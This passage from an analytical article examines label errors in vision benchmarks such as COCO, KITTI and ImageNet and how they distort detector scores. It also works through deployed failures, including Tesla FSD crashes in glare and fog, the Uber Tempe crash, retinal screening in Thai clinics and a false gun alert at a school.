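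A separate check also suggests a smaller problem on COCO. Experts reviewed 600 of its images and found that the original labels missed 13.1% of the visible objects, while the new labels missed 6.1%. The experts counted about eight objects per image, but the new labels contain about ten, so the experts may have used a narrower definition of an object or reviewed less crowded images.

If an annotator misses an object, training penalises the detector for finding it. If annotators skip mostly distant or half-hidden pedestrians, the detector learns to treat such people as background and will do the same on the road.

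In testing, missing boxes can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Suppose a photograph shows ten people, annotators boxed six of them, and a detector finds those six and two others. All eight detections are correct, but the two without boxes count as false alarms, so the recorded precision is 75% instead of 100%. The recorded recall is 100% instead of 80%, because the annotators didn't box the two people the detector missed.

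Both effects appear in the new scores. On COCO, the AP of the detector Grounding DINO fell from 56.9 to 52.1, mainly because the new labels include many small objects it misses. On KITTI, its AP rose from 29.2 to 39.4, presumably because many detections previously counted as false alarms were real cars and people.

The detector RT-DETR, trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5 when tested on those labels but 27.3 when tested on the new ones. Training it on the new labels instead raised its score on them by 34.1 points but lowered its score on the original ones by 44.0. These large changes probably come mostly from the "don't care" regions, where the two sets of labels follow opposite rules. On PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes, where the rules are more alike, training on the new labels raised RT-DETR's score on them by less than 2 points and barely changed its score on the original ones.

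On KITTI, Grounding DINO moved from fourth of six detectors to first, although the ranking was roughly stable on COCO and Penquitt and colleagues describe it as largely stable. A comparison between a general detector and one trained on a dataset's own labels can thus depend more on the labelling rules than on the detectors.

### ImageNet relabelled

Classification tests have a form of the same problem, because ImageNet allows only one label per image. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and named the result ReImageNet.

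Seven trained annotators worked through the classes in related groups and studied each class before labelling it. They drew a box around every listed object that stood out at first sight, so an image can have several valid labels.

About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from the 1,000 classes. Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but others take research to confirm. One snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" is a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

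Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of the images have more than one valid label. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had put this share at 11.0% in their 2021 study of label errors in popular test sets, and other projects had found between 14.9% and 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their thoroughness. They first asked annotators to label every visible object, but dropped the rule because the labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked.

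The new labels raised the scores of some models much more than others. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent, excluding images without a valid class. The last column covers 2,763 images whose only valid label conflicts with the original.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Gain | New labels, conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0 | 77.0 | 6.1 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 5.1 | 46.1 |
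| SigLIP 2 | 85.8 | 88.4 | 2.6 | 43.0 |
| DINOv3 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 1.2 | 35.9 |
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 0.05 | 35.6 |

Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 are multimodal language models, which answer in words. EVA-02 trained on ImageNet's labels and probably learned some of their mistakes. The old and new labels conflict on 4,150 images, including images with several valid labels. EVA-02 gave a newly accepted answer on about 1,400 of them, but its number of correct answers rose by only about 24 under the new labels. It must therefore have given the original label on at least 1,370 images where the new annotators had rejected it, which nearly cancelled the gain.

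EVA-02 could learn such mistakes if they recur in the training images. The class "tiger cat", for example, contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. A network trained on those labels may call a tiger a "tiger cat", which counts as correct under the original labels. A multimodal model that answers "tiger" is marked wrong until someone corrects the label.

Another part of the difference comes from more generous scoring, which now counts an answer as right if it matches any valid label. GPT-5.4 got about 2,450 more images right, but the labels conflict on at most 1,830 of those. So at least a quarter of its gain came from images whose original label was acceptable but which now allow other answers too.

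The annotators' tools may also have favoured some models, because annotators could see suggestions from a vision-language model and, in a later round of checks, from multimodal models. Such suggestions can sway people. When Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a proposed class for kitchen objects in COCO, that class received 90% of the votes, compared with 73% when they showed no proposal. On KITTI, proposals made no such difference. Correcting the labels narrowed the gap between EVA-02 and GPT-5.4, but EVA-02 stayed almost 14 points ahead.

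Tests derived from ImageNet also contain errors. Volkov and colleagues looked for images on which GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP 2 agreed with each other but not with the label. After subtracting the rate at which such agreement is wrong on ImageNet, they estimated at least 436 wrong labels among the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2 and 293 among the 13,334 of CounterAnimal. The estimate assumes that the two models share mistakes no more often on these tests than on ImageNet, which is doubtful for pictures chosen to be hard. Even if the estimate is right, errors in about 2% of CounterAnimal's labels could not explain a 30-point drop in accuracy between backgrounds.

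### Finding the wrong labels

Relabelling a whole dataset is expensive, so researchers have developed programs that pick out suspicious labels for people to check. For detection data, these programs compare a detector's boxes with the recorded ones. A confident detection with no matching recorded box may be an object that the annotators missed.

Penquitt and colleagues tested several methods on the real errors they had found. The simplest sends every unmatched detection to a reviewer. Another ranks those detections by the detector's confidence. ObjectLab also factors in how doubtful the labels of the whole image look. MetaDetect trains a second model to predict which detections are right, and loss inspection flags boxes where the detector's loss is unusually high. In the table, precision is the percentage of proposals that were real label errors, and recall is the percentage of label errors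 found.

| Method | COCO precision | COCO recall | KITTI precision | KITTI recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unmatched detections | 2.1 | 98.3 | 1.8 | 100.0 |
| Ranking by confidence | 37.9 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 62.3 |
| ObjectLab | 34.5 | 27.9 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| MetaDetect | 29.5 | 32.8 | 51.2 | 15.9 |
| Loss inspection | 13.9 | 31.1 | 21.3 | 24.8 |

Checking every unmatched detection on COCO would require reviewing almost 50 proposals for each real label error. Ranking by confidence beat the more elaborate methods but still missed about half of the errors. The comparison disadvantages loss inspection, which had to use a different detector. When only large, clear errors were counted, MetaDetect did best on KITTI, with a precision of 35.6% and a recall of 47.6%.

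These methods had looked better in earlier tests, which mostly used artificial errors. When a tester deletes boxes at random, many of them belong to large, clear objects that any detector finds. Real annotators tend to miss small and hidden objects. Detectors tend to miss the same objects, so they often cannot flag the missing boxes.

An earlier study, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), found a similar result for pedestrians in KITTI. At least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and even the best error-detection methods overlooked up to 66% of these errors. The errors they did find were quick to confirm. Eleven people needed about 38 seconds of work in total to judge whether a proposed box contained a pedestrian, while drawing a new box took about 44 seconds, not counting the time to check it.

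In classification, when a strong model disagrees with a label, the label is worth rechecking but may still be right. Volkov and colleagues describe a trial in which their trained annotators rechecked difficult images where GPT-4o had contradicted them. The annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases, and kept their own in the rest.

A developer who cares about a rare condition can avoid much of this difficulty by rechecking every image that shows it. In the set of 1,000 images, that means rechecking 20, provided someone has recorded which ones contain an occluded object.

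## What do failures of deployed systems show?

The risk of an accident depends not only on a detector's error rate on a test set, but also on whether the errors occur singly or in long runs, and on whether tracking software, other sensors or people make up for them.

### Ten misses in a row

Suppose a car's detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of video frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. At 30 frames a second, ten frames last a third of a second, so the detector would almost never overlook anyone for that long.

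Now suppose that one encounter in 20 happens in glare, where the detector misses every frame, and that in the other 19 it misses 5.3% of frames at random. It still misses 10% of frames overall, so its score on a set of single photographs is the same. But the chance of ten misses in a row is now about one in 20. A parked van or a bank of fog can have the same effect, because it is still there in the next frame.

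Developers can look for runs of misses in video by measuring how often one missed frame is followed by another. If a detector misses 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the next frame is also missed 10% of the time. If the next frame is instead missed 90% of the time, the chance that any given frame and the nine after it are all missed is about 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 4%.

Driving systems usually include a tracker, which links detections from successive frames and predicts where each object will be next. If the detector misses an object for a few frames, the tracker can rely on its prediction, so isolated misses do little harm. If the detector misses the object for longer, the prediction goes out of date, and the tracker can't follow an object the detector has never found.

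### From a missed object to a collision

Suppose a fleet of cars encounters pedestrians in the road a million times, 10,000 of them in glare, and the detector never finds the pedestrian in 5% of the encounters in glare, or 500. If another sensor finds the pedestrian in 80% of those 500, 100 remain, and if the driver brakes in time in 95% of those, five end in a collision. With the same detector but a less attentive driver, who brakes in time in only half of the 100, 50 would end in a collision.

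The percentages have to describe the dangerous moments rather than driving in general, because glare that blinds a camera can also dazzle the driver. If drivers brake in time in 95% of cases in good light but only 70% in glare, 100 detector failures in glare lead to 30 collisions instead of five. Drivers may also stop watching the road if the detector rarely fails, so fewer are ready when it does.

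### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. It relies on cameras alone. On 17 October 2024, the US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into four crashes that happened with FSD switched on in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

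NHTSA (2026) ended this first phase on 18 March 2026 with a summary. The count had risen to nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its cameras' visibility was poor or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers had revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't report how many crashes involved each of these two failures. A better tracker might have helped only where FSD had first detected the vehicle.

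On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and six more incidents that may be related. In 2024, NHTSA asked whether FSD reacts appropriately to poor visibility. It is now examining a narrower allegation, that FSD fails to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver.

Tesla began work on an update to this degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. It told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. That does not mean the update would have prevented them, since an earlier warning helps only if the driver reacts to it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

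Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the loss of performance in glare. If the name means that the network reads the sensor's raw values, the technique may preserve contrast that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not restore contrast in clipped pixels.

The glare, fog or dust and the late or absent warnings are documented. Poor visibility very likely caused the system to miss the vehicles, but this is an inference. NHTSA has not published the crash videos or a test of the same scenes in clear air, so outsiders cannot tell whether the images contained no trace of the vehicle or contained traces that the network failed to use.

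Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Its advertising has been bolder. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent on 2 July, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including a claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks Tesla whether each implies more capability than the system has. NHTSA adds that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for stepping in.

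Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions, including those on the details of each crash, the photon-counting tests and the changes to FSD. NHTSA had announced no outcome by early December 2026. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the agency usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027. It then either closes the case or presses for a recall.

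### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was in control, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, and the system reported no sensor failure.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame. The table follows the timeline in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

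| Seconds before impact | System's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
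| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path. So although it detected her more than five seconds before the impact, it never registered that she was walking across the road. It also never labelled her a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

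The car could probably still have stopped when the label first changed to "bicycle". It was then about 50 metres away and travelling at about 20 metres a second. The designers had limited braking to 7 m/s² and required it to build up gradually, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms. When the delay ended, the collision was unavoidable, and for unavoidable collisions the design called only for an alert and a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

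The operator had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. So the crash required a recognition failure, a braking rule, a disabled backup and a distracted operator.

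The unstable labels and the discarded positions are documented. Every label in the timeline came from radar or lidar, which both work in the dark. This counts against darkness, which is often mentioned as a cause. The label may have kept changing because a person walking beside a bicycle is an unusual combination, but that is an inference.

According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, the sensors had recorded enough information to identify her. But Uber's engineers knew about the crash when they revised the software, which weakens the claim.

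### Retinal photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so clinics in Thailand photograph the eyes of diabetic patients. Nurses usually sent the photographs to an eye specialist and waited a week or two for the result. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is a study of eleven clinics that used a Google system to assess the photographs on the spot.

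The system's designers had set it to reject any picture below a certain quality, to protect its accuracy. According to an MIT Technology Review article on the study, nurses often took the pictures in poor light while screening dozens of patients an hour, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist on another day. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures, and were frustrated when the system rejected one that they thought showed a healthy eye.

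A rejected picture doesn't count as a wrong diagnosis, so a system can be accurate and still fail many patients. If it rejects 21% of pictures and is right about 95% of the rest, only 75% of patients get a correct result that day. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease in a Thai trial of 7,651 patients, but that figure doesn't measure how often the system had no usable picture.

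The poor lighting and the rejections are documented, but not what share of the rejections the lighting caused. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports rejection rates of 8% to 39% in Thailand, which suggests that local conditions matter a great deal. Who takes the photograph may matter as much as the lighting. In a separate study described by MDedge, a medical news site, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were unusable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics, which employed a trained photographer.

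### A false gun alert in Maryland

On 20 October 2025, software that searches security video for guns raised an alert about a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He was holding an empty crisp packet. Police officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed him before they discovered the mistake.

The school district's security staff had already checked the alert, found it was mistaken and cancelled it. The principal did not realise this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert, which makes the software, expressed regret but said the process had worked as intended, because the software is meant to flag possible guns for a person to check.

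The false detection and the breakdown in communication are documented, but which factor caused the detector's error is not. The student said he had been holding the packet with both hands and one finger out, so he may have looked as if he was holding a gun. The packet's crumpled shape, its small size in the picture or the light could also have contributed.

Even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if guns are rare enough. Suppose a school's cameras see 5,000 objects in people's hands each day, and the software mistakes one in 100,000 of them for a gun. That is one false alarm every 20 school days. If a school year has 180 days and a real gun appears once in ten years, there are 90 false alarms for every real gun.

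### Why incident records cannot rank the factors

The most frequent factor in such cases is not necessarily the main weakness, because crash counts also depend on how far cars drove in each condition. Suppose a fleet had nine crashes in poor visibility and 90 in clear conditions. If 2% of its driving distance was in poor visibility, the crash rate there was about five times as high as in clear conditions. If 20% was, the crash rate in poor visibility was less than half the rate in clear conditions.

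NHTSA has asked Tesla for its cars' monthly mileage, broken down by model and by whether FSD, another assistance mode or the driver was in control. The figures will help compare FSD with other driving, but they won't give a crash rate for fog, because NHTSA did not ask for mileage by weather or light.

The nine crashes are also a selected group, because NHTSA looked for crashes in poor visibility. Its definition of poor visibility covers only conditions that the car can't clear, and the agency notes that wipers may deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness. A count from this investigation would therefore make glare and fog look common and ordinary darkness rare, whatever their true frequency. An investigation of crashes with partly hidden pedestrians would find different crashes on the same roads.

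Many failures are never recorded. If FSD misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time, there is no crash to report. Severe crashes can also go unrecorded. The office of Senator Markey, a critic of Tesla, noted in a letter that a crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to the company, and Tesla acknowledges in its own safety report that damage and poor mobile coverage can affect the data it captures.

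Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes involving FSD uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. If a company relies on the car's own assessment of visibility to search its logs for crashes in fog, it will also miss the crashes in which the car failed to detect the fog.

Reports can also arrive late. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its crash reports had come several months or more after the crash (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) found three more fatal US crashes in federal filings that list Autopilot or FSD as switched on. Redactions in those filings limit what the public can learn about the causes.

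Companies hold the most useful evidence. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many training and test examples of fog, glare and dust it used for the software that detects poor visibility, and how often that software was right. It has also asked for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. These figures would come much closer to an error rate for each factor than any list of crashes could, but Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential.

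Incident records are better at showing that a failure is possible and how it can lead to harm. A benchmark of single photographs would not have revealed that Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's track whenever her label changed. The clinics, like Beery and colleagues' camera traps, also exposed conditions that the developers' pictures lacked.

### Cameras alone or several sensors?

Tesla stopped fitting radar to its new cars in 2021. In August 2025, according to Electrek (2025), Musk wrote that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention" and asked which sensor should take precedence when they disagree. Teslarati reports that he was replying to Uber's chief executive, who had said that all of Uber's partners combined cameras, radar and lidar, and that he thought this was right but could be proven wrong.

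A camera and radar can disagree about whether a vehicle is ahead, and both simple rules for handling this have drawbacks. Suppose that in glare the camera misses 10% of the vehicles ahead and radar independently misses 20%. A car that brakes when either one reports a vehicle misses only 2%, but it also brakes for every false alarm from both. A car that brakes only when both report one has fewer false alarms but misses 28% of vehicles, more than it would with the camera alone. Ordinary car radar gives many false alarms because it has trouble distinguishing a stopped car from a sign or a bridge.

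But the software doesn't need a fixed rule for which sensor to trust when the camera and radar disagree. It can rely on the camera in clear air and give radar more weight when the camera faces the sun. Musk has accepted part of this argument, writing to Electrek's editor that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but that no such radar existed. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) says such radar has been widely available for years.

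The document in that headline is an internal Tesla paper that NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras. Electrek, which has long criticised Tesla's approach, concludes from the title that the paper almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss. That may be right, but a title is poor evidence of a test result, and nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA has published the paper's contents.

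The Tempe crash shows that adding sensors is not enough to prevent crashes. Uber's car had cameras, radar and lidar, and it detected the woman in time but still hit her. The Tesla crashes suggest that an additional sensor might help, because radar works much better than a camera in fog and dust and is good at detecting a vehicle straight ahead. It is still an inference that radar would have prevented any of them.

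Comparing companies can't settle the question either. Waymo's driverless taxis use cameras, radar and lidar, but IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* notes that they also keep to streets Waymo has already mapped in detail, so a lower crash rate could come from the maps. A fairer test would compare similar Teslas with and without radar in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked for any poor-visibility tests Tesla ran before and after the change.

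The case for several sensors is stronger when visibility is poor. Musk's objection concerns how to combine the sensors' readings, which better software can improve, but software can't recover a vehicle that fog has hidden from the camera. When the camera records a pedestrian clearly but the network mislabels them, training and tracking matter more than the choice of sensors.

### Detecting a degraded picture

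A system that can't interpret poor images can still be fairly safe if it detects them. The Thai screening system checked the quality of each picture and gave no result when it was too low. The patient lost a day, but did not receive a diagnosis based on a bad photograph. A car's vision system can't safely do the same on a motorway, because the driver needs time to take over. At 30 metres a second, a driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and react travels 150 metres, so a warning immediately before a crash comes too late.

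The car therefore has to detect poor visibility before it misses anything important, because an empty road and a road with an undetected lorry produce the same list of detections. Low confidence is not a reliable warning either, since some detectors, such as DETR in the tests by Mahin and colleagues, become more overconfident at night.

Software can instead examine the picture itself, for example by measuring contrast or counting clipped pixels. It can also check whether it still detects things that should be there, such as lane markings 80 metres ahead. Or it can learn from labelled examples of fog, glare and dust, though it may miss kinds of dust that were not in its training set.

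A second type of sensor provides a more independent check. If radar repeatedly detects a vehicle that the camera does not, one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down before identifying which. The disagreement between sensors that Musk treats as a source of risk is useful here as a warning. Several cameras can provide a similar check when glare affects only one of them, but not in fog, which affects them all.

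False warnings limit how sensitive such a monitor can be. Suppose visibility is poor in 1% of driving minutes, and a monitor warns the driver in 95% of those minutes but also in 2% of clear ones. In 10,000 minutes, it would give 95 justified warnings and 198 false ones. Drivers may learn to ignore a warning that is wrong about two times out of three. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers.

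Slowing down does less harm than falsely alerting the driver, and it doesn't depend on a fast human reaction. Suppose fog lets a car detect a stopped vehicle only 50 metres ahead. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 79 metres to stop from 30 metres a second, so it will hit the vehicle. From 20 metres a second, it needs only 39 metres. To choose a safe speed, the system needs a reliable estimate of how far it can see, but it doesn't have to recognise anything hidden in the fog.
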